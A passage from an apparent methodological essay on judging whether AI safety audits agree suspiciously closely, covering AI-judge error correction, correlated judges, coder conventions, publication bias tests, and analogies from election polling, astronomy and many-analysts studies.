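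JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the second dataset correctly, but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 78%, because human coders labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as failures. More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge flagged were acceptable. Its published scores imply a true positive rate of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 12%, which would shrink real differences between systems' failure rates by 36%, compared with 12% for JADES.

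The first dataset was created by the team that built JADES, and the second by the team that built another of the judges. A dataset may favour its makers' idea of a failure, though JADES ranked first on both. The human labels also have flaws. On the first dataset, the coders' agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Mu counted answers they had marked "partially successful" as failures.

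### Correcting for judge errors

If the reviewer knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With the judge from the first example, an observed rate of 45% becomes (0.45 − 0.3)/0.5, or 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing.

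The correction costs precision, because dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies the uncertainty. To estimate the two error rates, people have to label some outputs that the judge has also scored. If the audit has *n* outputs, and people label *m*₁ real failures and *m*₀ acceptable outputs, Lee and colleagues give a variance that, for failure rates, becomes

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁]/(TPR − FPR)²

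where *p* is the observed rate. With 1,000 outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the uncorrected 45% has a margin of error of 3 points, and the corrected 30% has one of 15. Adding more outputs would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. In fact, if people had simply graded 200 outputs chosen at random, and nobody had used the AI judge, the margin would have been about 6 points. With a judge as accurate as JADES was on Mu's second dataset, the corrected rate would have a margin of about 5 points, so the judge would be worth using.

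The correction can also increase the error if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two AI models answered biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it appeared 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking the first model's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the second.

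Fiedler therefore recommends estimating the error rates separately for each system and reporting how far they differ. This check can still miss problems. On mathematics questions, it showed no clear difference in the judge's performance on the two models, yet the shared correction put the first model 8.9 points behind when the two were practically level. A method called PPI++ did better on those questions. It starts from the human labels for each system and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them, so a poor judge has little influence. But it needs human labels for every system, and on the biology questions it still overstated the first model's lead.

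### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges from different companies can still share errors, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence this costs among nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled, took the majority label as correct, and recorded which items each model got wrong. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges is then

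*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

This is the same calculation that showed ten correlated audits to be less informative than ten independent ones. The effective number of independent judges can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges someone adds. For the human annotators, the corresponding figure was 5.79.

The nine models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is decent evidence, but far weaker than it would be from nine independent judges, whose agreement would be nearly certain to be right.

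Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a somewhat higher figure for ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two styles of instructions. The judges picked the better of two responses, and all ten gave a usable verdict on 1,133 pairs. The average error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones. On a dataset of safety judgments, that number fell to 2.89.

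Choosing the best models from competing companies didn't produce independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the main dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independence, with a correlation of about 0.07 between a leading model's errors and an open model's. But the three leading models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

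These studies measured judges that scored the same items. Audits with separate outputs can't share individual mistakes in this way, so a reviewer shouldn't count three audits as 1.41 just because these three models judged them. But judges that err on the same items probably have trouble with the same kinds of answer. If so, their error rates will be similar, and the audits' failure rates will be too high or too low together.

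### Human coders and their conventions

Auditors who use human judges often train them first. The judges grade a practice batch, discuss the cases they disagree about and settle on a rule. Their agreement rises, and the auditors report it as a sign of reliability, which it is. But it shows only that the judges learned the same rule, and that rule may be a bad one.

A model may decline a harmful request and then explain the subject in general terms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found such answers among those on which AI judges disagreed most. One team could teach its coders to count these answers as failures, and another could teach its coders to accept them. The coders within each team might agree almost perfectly, and the two teams might still publish very different rates. If the second team had used the first team's training material, their rates would match, but the match would not show which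 rule was right.

Without such a rule, people disagree considerably. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.6%, but the first marked 161 pairs as harmful and the second only 103, which gives failure rates of 15% and 10%. An AI judge marked 163 and was closer to the first person than the two people were to each other. If the second person had worked alone, the same judge would have looked too severe.

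AI annotators have this problem too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of them gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of items, and the researchers expect people to differ more. Such disagreement isn't always due to carelessness, since *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who label AI images for safety, cites earlier findings that coders' own experience and moral intuitions affect what they consider harmful. Training can suppress these differences, but someone still has to decide whose view to adopt as the rule.

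The severity cut-off can affect failure rates more than any of these factors. The BBC found some problem in 91% of answers, but a significant problem in only 51%. Two audits that both count "some" harm will report more similar rates than if one counted only "significant" harm, even though the choice of cut-off doesn't change the systems being tested.

Coders are also least consistent at cut-offs. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people graded 225 prompts on a four-point scale of harm, and when they disagreed, they were usually only one grade apart. After the researchers reduced the scale to two classes, agreement was a moderate 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had deliberately chosen borderline prompts, so agreement should be higher on ordinary ones. Still, a cut-off between two grades that people often confuse will turn small disagreements into different failure rates.

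### Re-scoring every audit with every judge

The decisive check is to score every audit's stored outputs with every audit's judge. Each judge keeps its own rubric and cut-off, and the reviewer hides which audit and system each output came from. The results form a grid with a row for each audit's outputs and a column for each judge. Each audit's published rate is in the cell for its own outputs and its own judge. Because every judge scores the same outputs, differences within a row can't come from chance in which outputs an audit sampled.

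This needn't be expensive. If five audits each stored 200 outputs and five judges scored every output, that would be 5,000 verdicts in total, which is a small job for AI models. The reviewer should add a column of human verdicts, at least for a sample, since the AI judges may all make the same mistakes. If a team didn't keep its outputs, generating new ones is a poor substitute, because the system may have changed since.

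| Pattern in the grid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rates are close in every column, at about the same level | The audited outputs do fail at similar rates, unless the judges share a bias |
| Rates are close within each column, but the level changes between columns | The audits resemble one another, but the percentage depends on the judge |
| Rates are close only under the judge that the audits shared | The shared judge hid real differences |
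| Rates are close only where each audit's outputs meet its own judge | Differences between outputs and between judges offset each other |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell filled in such a grid for their five tests, using five prompt lists, five judges and 13 open models. They generated each response once and had all five judges score it. With its own judge, ForbiddenQuestions gave a failure rate of 97%. The same responses had a failure rate of about 45% under StrongREJECT's judge, 35% under HarmEval's, 29% under HEx-PHI's and 12% under JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions judge also gave rates near the ceiling on the other tests' prompts, so audits that shared it would have agreed closely on almost any set of models.

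The grid also shows a near-match that could be mistaken for independent confirmation. With their own prompts and judges, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT gave average scores of 0.20 and 0.21, where 1 is the most harmful. The two tests use different judge models and cut-offs, and their judges gave 12% and 45% to identical responses. The judges clearly don't apply the same standard, so the match is probably a coincidence of prompts and judges.

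Changing the judge moved a model's rate more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points compared with 9.9. The judge had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Their grid also can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its rubric, because the two always changed together.

In other cases, re-scoring changes little. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a second AI judge re-scored all 15,822 responses and found a failure rate of 50.0%, against the first judge's 53.6%. Across models, the two judges' failure rates had a correlation of 0.989. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two new judges re-scored the stored responses of five models, and no accuracy score moved by more than 1.5 points.

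These results make it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the rates. They are weaker evidence that the rates are right, because the judges were leading models from different companies, and Hossain and colleagues found that such models' errors are strongly correlated. In *EmbodiSafety*, the scoring criteria also stayed the same. A reviewer should change the rubric as well as the judge model, since rewording alone changed some of Zhang's rates so much.

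The reviewer should then repeat the comparison for each type of test item. In Zhang's experiment, changing the judge's wording moved the harmful share by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test items, so they must have caused most of the movement in the overall rates. An audit without them might have looked very stable under the same 12 wordings.

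### Comparing verdicts item by item

Two judges can give the same overall rate but fail different outputs. The AI judge marked 163 of the 1,050 pairs as harmful and the first coder marked 161, but they disagreed about 48 pairs. The judge alone marked 25 of these and the coder alone marked 23, so the disagreements almost cancelled out.

The published scores for JailbreakBench's judge on Mu's second dataset imply that it missed 18 of the 73 real failures and wrongly flagged 30 acceptable responses. It therefore reported 85 failures out of 330, or 26%, compared with the human figure of 22%. The two rates are close only because this dataset's mix of failures and acceptable responses made the two kinds of mistake nearly balance. On a system with a true failure rate of 5%, the same error rates would produce an observed rate of about 15%.

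For each pair of judges, the reviewer should count the outputs that both failed, only the first failed, only the second failed, and both passed. The middle two counts show how much the judges disagree, while the difference between their failure rates shows only how unequal those two counts are. The reviewer should then read a sample of the disputed outputs, which often reveals the rule the judges apply differently. The reviewer should also read some outputs on which the judges agreed, because a mistake they share won't appear among the disputed ones.

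### The case for a common judge

Teams still have a good reason to share a judge, because separate judges can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems both have a true failure rate of 30%. One team uses a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 and reports 45%. Another uses a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 and reports about 31%. Readers would conclude that the second system is much safer, but the whole difference comes from the judges. If both teams had used the same judge, the expected rates would have been equal. Even an inaccurate shared judge ranks two systems correctly on average, as long as its error rates are the same for both.

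Its drawback is that agreement between audits becomes weaker evidence. If ten teams use one judge and all report about 40%, they have tested the systems ten times without testing the judge. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the audits are for. Someone choosing between two systems mostly needs a fair comparison, whereas someone who wants to know how often AI gives dangerous advice needs an accurate percentage.

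Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a standards body could require every judge to pass the same checks against human labels, on responses from current models and for each category of harm, rather than require everyone to use one judge. That would keep some variety among judges, but readers still couldn't safely compare the raw failure rates, since two judges can both pass and have different error rates.

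It would be better for each team to publish two failure rates, one from a common judge and one from its own judge or human coders. The first would allow comparisons between audits, and the second could expose errors in the common judge. If the teams also kept their outputs, anyone who found a fault in the common judge could fix it and re-score all the earlier audits.

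## Checking for selective publication and convergence on known figures

Audits can agree closely even if they share no test items and no judge. Teams may have withheld results that looked wrong, or adjusted the analysis until the results looked right. Re-scoring stored outputs can't reveal this, because the outputs of unpublished audits aren't available. Medical researchers usually use a funnel plot and Egger's test to look for missing studies, but both can mislead badly when the result is a failure rate.

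### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot has one dot for each study. The dot's horizontal position shows the study's result, and its height shows the study's precision, with the smallest standard errors at the top. Large studies should land near the true value and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If the true failure rate is 40%, nearly all audits of 1,000 outputs will fall within 3 points of it, and nearly all audits of 100 outputs will fall within 10 points. If small audits with low failure rates stay unpublished, the bottom left corner of the funnel will be empty, and the published small audits will have higher failure rates on average than the large ones.

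Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a straight line through the results,

*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *s*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is a study's result and *s*ᵢ its standard error, and more precise studies count for more. If results have nothing to do with precision, *b* should be close to zero. If *b* is clearly above zero, the less precise studies tend to report higher results.

Statisticians call this pattern a small-study effect. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, stress that the pattern alone isn't enough to identify its cause, since small medical trials may also be less rigorous or enrol patients who respond more strongly to treatment. AI audits can similarly show this pattern even when every audit is published. A small team might write 50 unusually hard prompts by hand while a large one generates 10,000 easier ones, so the small audit would report a higher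 failure rate.

### Why failure rates distort both

The standard error of a failure rate depends on the rate itself as well as on the number of outputs. Below 50%, an audit that happens to find more failures gets a larger standard error and drops lower on the plot. Here are three audits of 100 outputs each:

| Failures | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.71 |
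| 5 | 2.2 points | 0.46 |
| 8 | 2.7 points | 0.37 |

The audit with two failures looks about twice as precise as the one with eight, though they are the same size. Many analysts instead use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of failures to non-failures, but then the audit with the fewest failures looks the least precise, and the plot leans the other way.

Egger's test can mislead even when failure rates are near 40%, where the standard error hardly changes. For example, five audits of 100 outputs each might find ordinary failure rates of 36%, 39%, 41%, 44% and 47%. Their standard errors range only from 4.80 to 4.99 points, but they rise in step with the rates because the audits are all the same size. Egger's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, which a reviewer could easily take as strong evidence of missing audits, although it comes entirely from the formula for the standard error.

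The usual remedy is to put the sample size on the vertical axis, since the number of outputs doesn't depend on how many of them failed. Peters' test similarly replaces the standard error in Egger's test with 1/*n*. Peters and colleagues proposed it in 2006 for trials that compare two treatments, after simulations in which Egger's test gave too many false positives. With five audits of equal size, the dots all lie at the same height and Peters' test can't be calculated, because audits of one size contain no information about whether failure rates vary with size.

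Advice on single proportions is divided. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* recommends against funnel plots and Egger's test because they assume "positive" results are more likely to be published, and there is no agreed definition of a positive result for a proportion. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, a review of infection control in poorer countries, lists that advice along with two alternatives, which are to use the tests with caution or to plot study size against log odds, as Hunter and colleagues suggest. The reviewers ran Egger's test anyway and took a p-value of 0.001 as evidence of missing studies. They may have been right, but the five audits show that a p-value this small can arise when none are missing.

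Judging a funnel plot by eye is no safer than using a statistical test. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated two measures meant to mimic visual judgment. Both often gave false positives and false negatives for bias, unless the number of studies was very large.

### Why funnel plots say little about AI audits

Even with sample size on the vertical axis, a funnel plot needs many studies of very different sizes. Many AI audits use between 50 and a few hundred test items, and a reviewer may find only five or six audits of the same question. Brini and Leung repeat a rule of thumb that a regression across studies needs at least ten studies for each variable. Egger's and Peters' tests are regressions with one variable, so most collections of audits are too small for either.

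The reported sample size also often overstates an audit's precision in a funnel plot. Suppose an audit gives 80 coding tasks to ten equally good models and scores 800 outputs. If the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks and vary in difficulty as much as Veracode's four flaw types do, the average has a standard error of about 4.2 points, the same as for about 140 independent outputs. Plotting the audit at 800 puts it near the top of the funnel with the precise studies, but it belongs near the bottom. The reviewer should instead plot the number of separate test items, which is still a rough measure of precision but a much better one.

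### How selection creates agreement

People usually think of selective publication as a source of bias in the average, but it also makes the published results agree more closely. Suppose many teams audit the same system, and only those that find more than its true failure rate publish. Their results follow the upper half of a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of all the results, the upper half has

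mean = true rate + σ√(2/π) ≈ true rate + 0.8σ

standard deviation = σ√(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.6σ

With a true rate of 40% and 100 outputs per audit, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 4.9 points. The published audits will average about 44%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A reader who sees only those audits will find them consistent and trust a figure about 4 points too high.

The left-tail test for excess agreement will usually miss this kind of selective publication. With five published audits, the selection should lower the average Cochran's Q from 4 to about 1.4, but Q has to fall below 0.30 to reach the 0.01 threshold. A funnel plot won't help either, because all the audits are the same size.

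Teams may also favor results that are close to a well-known figure. Suppose the true rate is 40%, the well-known figure is 45%, and teams publish only results between 40% and 50%. The published results will average 43.6% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about half of what chance alone would produce, and will seem to confirm the well-known figure.

### Who gains from high and low rates

Some auditors gain from a high failure rate. An advocacy group that wants regulation gets more attention with a rate of 60% than with 10%, and so does a company like Veracode, which sells protection against the failures it counts. Academic researchers who invent a new way to break a model's safeguards also want their method to succeed often. Developers have the opposite incentive when they test their own products. These incentives can bias results even when everyone is honest, because teams naturally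 look harder for faults in a result they didn't want.

Selective publication can go unnoticed when auditors have opposite incentives. Suppose the true failure rate is 40%, and critics publish only results above it while developers publish an equal number of results below it. Together, the published results will look like a complete set, with an average of 40% and the expected spread, but the critics' audits will average 44% and the developers' 36%. A reviewer should therefore sort audits by who paid for them before looking at the spread. A gap between the groups may still have another cause, such as different test items.

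Little is known about how often this happens in AI evaluation. The clearest case from 2025 involves a leaderboard, where higher scores are better. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the variants' true level. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead would be genuine.

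There seems to be no comparable evidence from 2025 or 2026 for audits of harmful, insecure or misleading output. Nobody has published a count of how many such audits teams complete but don't publish, or compared the unpublished results with the published ones. A reviewer therefore can't correct for selection with a standard figure. The incentives make selective publication plausible, and better-documented cases in other fields show how people argue about it.

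### Election polls that agree too well

Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, examined the swing-state polls of October 2024. He calculated that in a tied race, about 55% of polls with those sample sizes should show a lead of no more than 2.5 points for either side, but almost 80% did. If the polls were independent, the odds of this were 1 in 9.5 trillion, according to a passage quoted in Hot Air (2024). Silver suspected that pollsters were herding towards one another's results.

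A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research examined the 2024 election polls. AAPOR (2025) reports that in the last two weeks of the campaign, the leads in polls of the same battleground state had an average standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of 3.5 points for polls of 800 randomly chosen people. The 2024 polls therefore seem to agree more closely than chance would predict, and the earlier polls had little or no variation beyond chance. The earlier result is also odd, because polls have other errors, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues note in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that published margins of error generally leave out these other errors.

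But pollsters don't report simple random samples, and many weight theirs to match the last election's result. Suppose 95% of each party's earlier voters stay loyal and everyone reports their past vote correctly. Weighting then removes the chance error from reaching too many of one party's earlier voters, and the standard deviation for 800 people drops from 3.5 points to about 1.5. A spread of 2.3 points would then be larger than chance predicts. As with AI models tested on a fixed set of coding tasks, the same results can look too close or too far apart depending on the variance formula.

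The task force tested this explanation on respondents' answers from dozens of polls. Before weighting, the polls' errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The pollsters' own weights reduced it to 4.8, and the task force's demographic weights to 5.2. The task force wasn't trying to match anyone's published result, so ordinary weighting can evidently produce most of the narrowing.

AAPOR also looked for herding directly. A pollster who copies others should be closer to polls from the week before than to those from the week after. Only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier polls, and AAPOR found no general pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when the average barely moves for weeks, a pollster who copied last week's polls will also be close to next week's. The test also can't include unpublished polls, and AAPOR acknowledges that some sponsors may release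 only the results they like.

Selective release can be mistaken for accuracy. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found Republican-affiliated pollsters slightly more accurate than others in 2024. It suggests they may tend to publish Republican-friendly numbers in most elections, which would make them more accurate whenever the average poll errs towards the Democrats, as it did by 2.7 points that year.

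Shared weighting is the better-supported explanation for 2024, though it doesn't rule out some herding. After the election, Silver still thought pollsters had herded. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* explains that herding can make each poll more accurate, but averaging the polls then helps less because they all contain much the same information. Shared weighting has a similar drawback if the common assumptions are wrong.

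Britain's polls were much less accurate in 2015. On average, the final polls put the Conservatives and Labour on 34% each, and none had the Conservatives more than a point ahead. The Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, blamed samples with too many Labour supporters. They also found that estimates of the Conservative lead drew closer together in the final week, which was consistent with herding, although they thought deliberate collusion unlikely. Number Cruncher Politics' *Is there evidence of pollsters herding?* looked at each party's share separately and found that the final polls varied about 1.8 times as much as theory predicts. Both findings can be true, because polls can agree on the gap between the main parties and still disagree about their shares.

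Australian polls made a similar mistake in 2019. Nearly all of them gave Labor 51% or 52% against the conservative Coalition, but Labor got 48.5%. The physicist Brian Schmidt put the odds against sixteen independent polls agreeing so closely at more than 100,000 to 1, according to Synergia Foundation's *Australia's pre-election polls prove inaccurate*. An industry inquiry, whose chair wrote The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure?*, traced the error mainly to samples with too many graduates and politically engaged people. Those samples explain the error but not the close agreement between polls. Herding could explain the agreement, though it would not by itself have put Labor ahead.

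### Distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud

Astronomers had a similar argument about the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own, which they use to work out the distances to other galaxies. They express this distance as a distance modulus, the difference between how bright a star looks and how bright it really is. A change of 0.1 in the modulus changes the distance by about 5%.

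Before 2001, published values for the distance modulus of the Large Magellanic Cloud, a logarithmic measure of its distance, ranged from 18.1 to 18.8, a much wider spread than their error bars implied. That year, a prominent Hubble Space Telescope project adopted 18.50 ± 0.10. Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures…*, collected 31 later measurements and found that 21 were within half an error bar of 18.50, when 12 would be expected.

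Schaefer added up the squared distances from 18.50, measured in error bars, and got 20.3 where 31 was expected, which is only mildly surprising. But three measurements contributed 14.0 of that total, and the other 28 added only 6.3. The three outliers had nearly hidden how tightly the rest clustered. Schaefer then compared the whole distribution with a bell curve, using a test less sensitive to outliers, and got a probability of 0.0023. The left-tail test has the same weakness as the sum of squares, because one or two outlying audits can hide a tight cluster among the rest. A reviewer with enough audits should therefore look at the whole distribution as well as Q.

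Schaefer considered three explanations: shared data and methods, error bars that were too large, and a bandwagon effect. In a bandwagon effect, astronomers would look harder for mistakes when a result differed from 18.50, or choose reasonable inputs that brought it closer. To tell the explanations apart, Schaefer compared the Large Cloud with the Small Magellanic Cloud. Astronomers measure both in much the same way, but the Hubble project had not given a value for the small one. The table shows the median gap between the results and the standard value, in units of each result's error bar. This should be about 0.68 if the error bars are right.

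| Period | Large Cloud | Small Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1999 | 1.24 | 1.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 2003–2007 | 0.43 | 1.2 |

Only the galaxy with a well-known figure shows the tightening, as we would expect from a bandwagon effect. The comparison is clever, but the last value for the Small Magellanic Cloud is based on only five papers.

de Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, compiled 233 measurements and came to a different conclusion. They thought strong publication bias unlikely, and blamed shared data. Of 37 distances from 2001 to 2009 that used Cepheids (pulsating stars whose rhythm reveals their true brightness) and similar stars, 22 drew on one large catalogue, OGLE II. Many also used the same calibrations. Schaefer had judged 29 of the 31 papers independent, largely because the teams calibrated their stars in different ways.

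They also disagreed about timing. Schaefer ruled out the catalogue as the cause because it was available before 2000, too early for a change around 2002. De Grijs and colleagues replied that it came out in convenient form in 1999 and that papers using it would take another year and a half to two years to appear. That timing fits the change about as well as the Hubble announcement does, so we can't tell from the date which of the two caused it.

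Crandall and Ratra (2015) later analysed 232 of the measurements in *Non-Gaussian Error Distributions of LMC Distance Moduli Measurements*. They found that 42 values were at least two error bars from the weighted average, when 11 would be expected. Only seven were that far from the median, partly because the median has a much larger uncertainty, which Crandall and Ratra add to every error bar, so each measurement is fewer error bars from the centre. They thought shared data was a more likely cause of the narrow distribution than publication bias, but could not rule out either.

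The agreed figure turned out to be very accurate. *A distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud* (2019) used pairs of stars that eclipse each other and got 18.48, within about 1% of the old distance. The British polls were also unusually close together, but they were badly wrong. As with Mendel's peas, excess agreement is very weak evidence of whether the shared figure is right.

The clustering does affect how certain we should be. One astronomer had averaged 14 of the newer measurements and reported 18.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02. Schaefer advised using 0.10 instead, and de Grijs and colleagues recommended 0.09. They disagreed about what caused the clustering, but both declined to treat the measurements as independent confirmation. A reviewer of AI audits can do the same without first proving whether the teams shared data or followed one another.

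### Checks a reviewer can run

Sturgis and colleagues recommended that British pollsters register each poll before starting fieldwork, with its intended sample size, dates and weighting. AI audits should be registered too, with a plan that specifies the systems, instrument and exclusions. The reviewer can then compare the plan with the published method. The reviewer can also count how many registered audits were never published, which nobody would know without registration. If five of ten registered audits were published with an average failure rate of 44%, and the missing five averaged 36%, the overall average is 40%.

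**Unpublished and mandated audits.** The reviewer should ask every team, and the organisations that fund audits, for completed work they didn't publish. Audits that a regulator or customer requires are especially useful if somebody has to report the results whatever they are. If the failure rates in required audits have a wider spread or a different average from those in voluntary ones, selective publication becomes a serious possibility. The comparison has to use the same estimand, since a required audit may cover different risks.

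The reviewer can list the audits by the date each team fixed its analysis, mark when a well-known figure appeared, and compare the spread of failure rates before and after. A pollster-style test of earlier against later results is worth adding only if the average has moved. A better check, based on Schaefer's comparison, is to look at a similar kind of failure that has no well-known figure and was measured by similar teams with similar methods. If rates converge only where there is a well-known figure, shared methods are a less convincing explanation.

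Teams planning new audits can prevent much of the problem by hiding the failure rate from themselves. One person adds a secret number to it, and the others choose the exclusions and the severity threshold before learning what the number was. They can still check for broken tests and missing outputs, but they can't tell whether a change brings the result closer to 45%.

For finished audits, the nearest substitute is Schaefer's advice to report the result under every reasonable combination of choices. Suppose a team could have used any of four judges, three thresholds and two exclusion rules, which makes 24 combinations. If the team chose without regard to the result, its published rate has a 1 in 24 chance of being the closest of the 24 possible rates to the known figure. For three independent teams with 24 combinations each, the chance that all three published the closest rate is 1 in 13,824.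 The reviewer should still ask why each team made its choices, because a team that deliberately copied the method behind the known figure would also get a rate close to it.

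## Learning how much independent teams usually differ

When a team reports its failure rate under 24 combinations of choices, readers can see how much that rate could have varied. They still don't know which combination another team would have picked or which options the first team never thought of, and a reviewer needs other teams to find out.

In a many-analysts study, organisers give several teams the same data and the same question, and the teams work separately until they have submitted their answers. Because the data are the same, any differences between the answers come from the teams' choices and mistakes rather than from sampling luck. A reviewer needs an estimate of how large these differences are before claiming that audits vary less than expected.

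### Human teams with identical data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data, covering 146,028 pairs of players and referees, to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means that a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card are twice as high. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

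The full range exaggerates the disagreement. The highest estimate was so imprecise that its 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 79. The middle fifteen estimates all fell between 1.21 and 1.39. That spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly the standard error of a typical team's estimate. Switching to another team would therefore have changed the estimate about as much as chance variation in the data.

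Menkveld and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in finance when they had 164 teams test six hypotheses on the same trading data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between teams was about as large as the standard error within a single analysis. Menkveld and colleagues call this spread the nonstandard error. If the standard and nonstandard errors are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4, times what any one team reports.

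In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) investigated where such differences come from. They had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

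The organisers then tried to predict the results from 107 of the teams' decisions and the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. A reviewer therefore can't use a table of methods to work out how much audits should be expected to differ, because two audits with similar documented methods may still differ through choices too small for anyone to write down.

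Prior beliefs may matter more than this suggests. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later reanalysis of the same data, which found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with the models they chose and the results they reported.

In brain imaging, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans and nine yes-or-no questions about which regions were active. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about gambles (*fMRI data of mixed gambles*). *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from under 6% on some questions to 84% on another. On one question, 37% of teams answered yes, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed almost half the time.

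Independent teams sometimes agree. When 38 teams analysed brain activity measured with light, at least 80% gave the same answer to five of seven questions about the whole group, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*. So close agreement on a clear yes-or-no question is no reason for suspicion.

The organisers of many-analysts studies may also have picked questions on which people were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reduces this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, each reanalysed by at least five people. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

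The effect sizes agreed much less than the conclusions did. Only 34% of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. At a failure rate of 40%, that tolerance would be roughly 2 percentage points. The reanalysts had also seen the original papers, which may have made their results more similar. It is therefore fairly ordinary for several audits to conclude that a problem is common, but a reviewer should ask why if they all put its rate within 2 points of 40%.

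### Whether vague questions cause the disagreement

Critics object that these studies partly measure how differently teams interpret the question. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean a simple comparison of how many cards each group receives, or a comparison between players who behave alike and play in the same position, which is closer to a test of discrimination. Two teams that estimate different quantities can get different results and both be right. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and three teams used none.

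Some of the choices were also questionable. Several teams controlled for a player's club or league, but the data recorded club and league only at the time of collection, while the red cards covered whole careers. The teams argued about whether using these controls was defensible, and one team leader suspected that it explained some of the nonsignificant results.

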